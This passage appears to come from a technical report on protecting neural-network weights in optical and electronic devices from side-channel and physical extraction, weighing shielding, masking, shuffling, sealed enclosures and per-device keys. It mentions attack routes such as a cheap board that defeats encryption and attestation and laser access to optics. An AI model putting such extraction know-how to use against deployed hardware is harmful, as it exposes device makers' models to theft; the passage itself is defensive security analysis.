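A metal shield may be enough against an attacker who is only nearby. If the shield makes the radio signal 100 times weaker, the attacker must collect 10,000 times as many traces, so an attack that needed five minutes of recording would need about five weeks. This applies to both optical and electronic devices, provided the designer also filters the cables, which can carry the signal out.

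A thief or owner can connect to those cables, so the device first needs encrypted storage and memory to block the easiest attacks. Masked digital logic is the strongest of the remaining protections, followed by switching between versions of the weights and shuffling. These protections delay an attacker, but tests so far give little indication of how long. A camera that runs its network ten times a second produces 3 million traces in three and a half days. In optical hardware, balanced heaters and stored versions of the weights look practical, while masking would use up too much precision on most current machines.

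An attacker who opens the device can use a board costing less than $1,000 to defeat encryption and attestation on a server with socketed memory, and can reach the optics with a laser. The main protection left is a sealed enclosure, which suits a 3-watt camera chip much better than it suits today's optical processors.

The maker can also reduce what a successful attacker gains. If each device has its own key, a key stolen from one won't unlock the others. Lee and colleagues describe training a model around the converter errors of one particular chip, so that its weights work less well on any other. Optical chips have many individual errors that could be used this way, but the maker would have to adjust the model for every unit, and a thief with some images similar to the training data could probably retrain the stolen copy.
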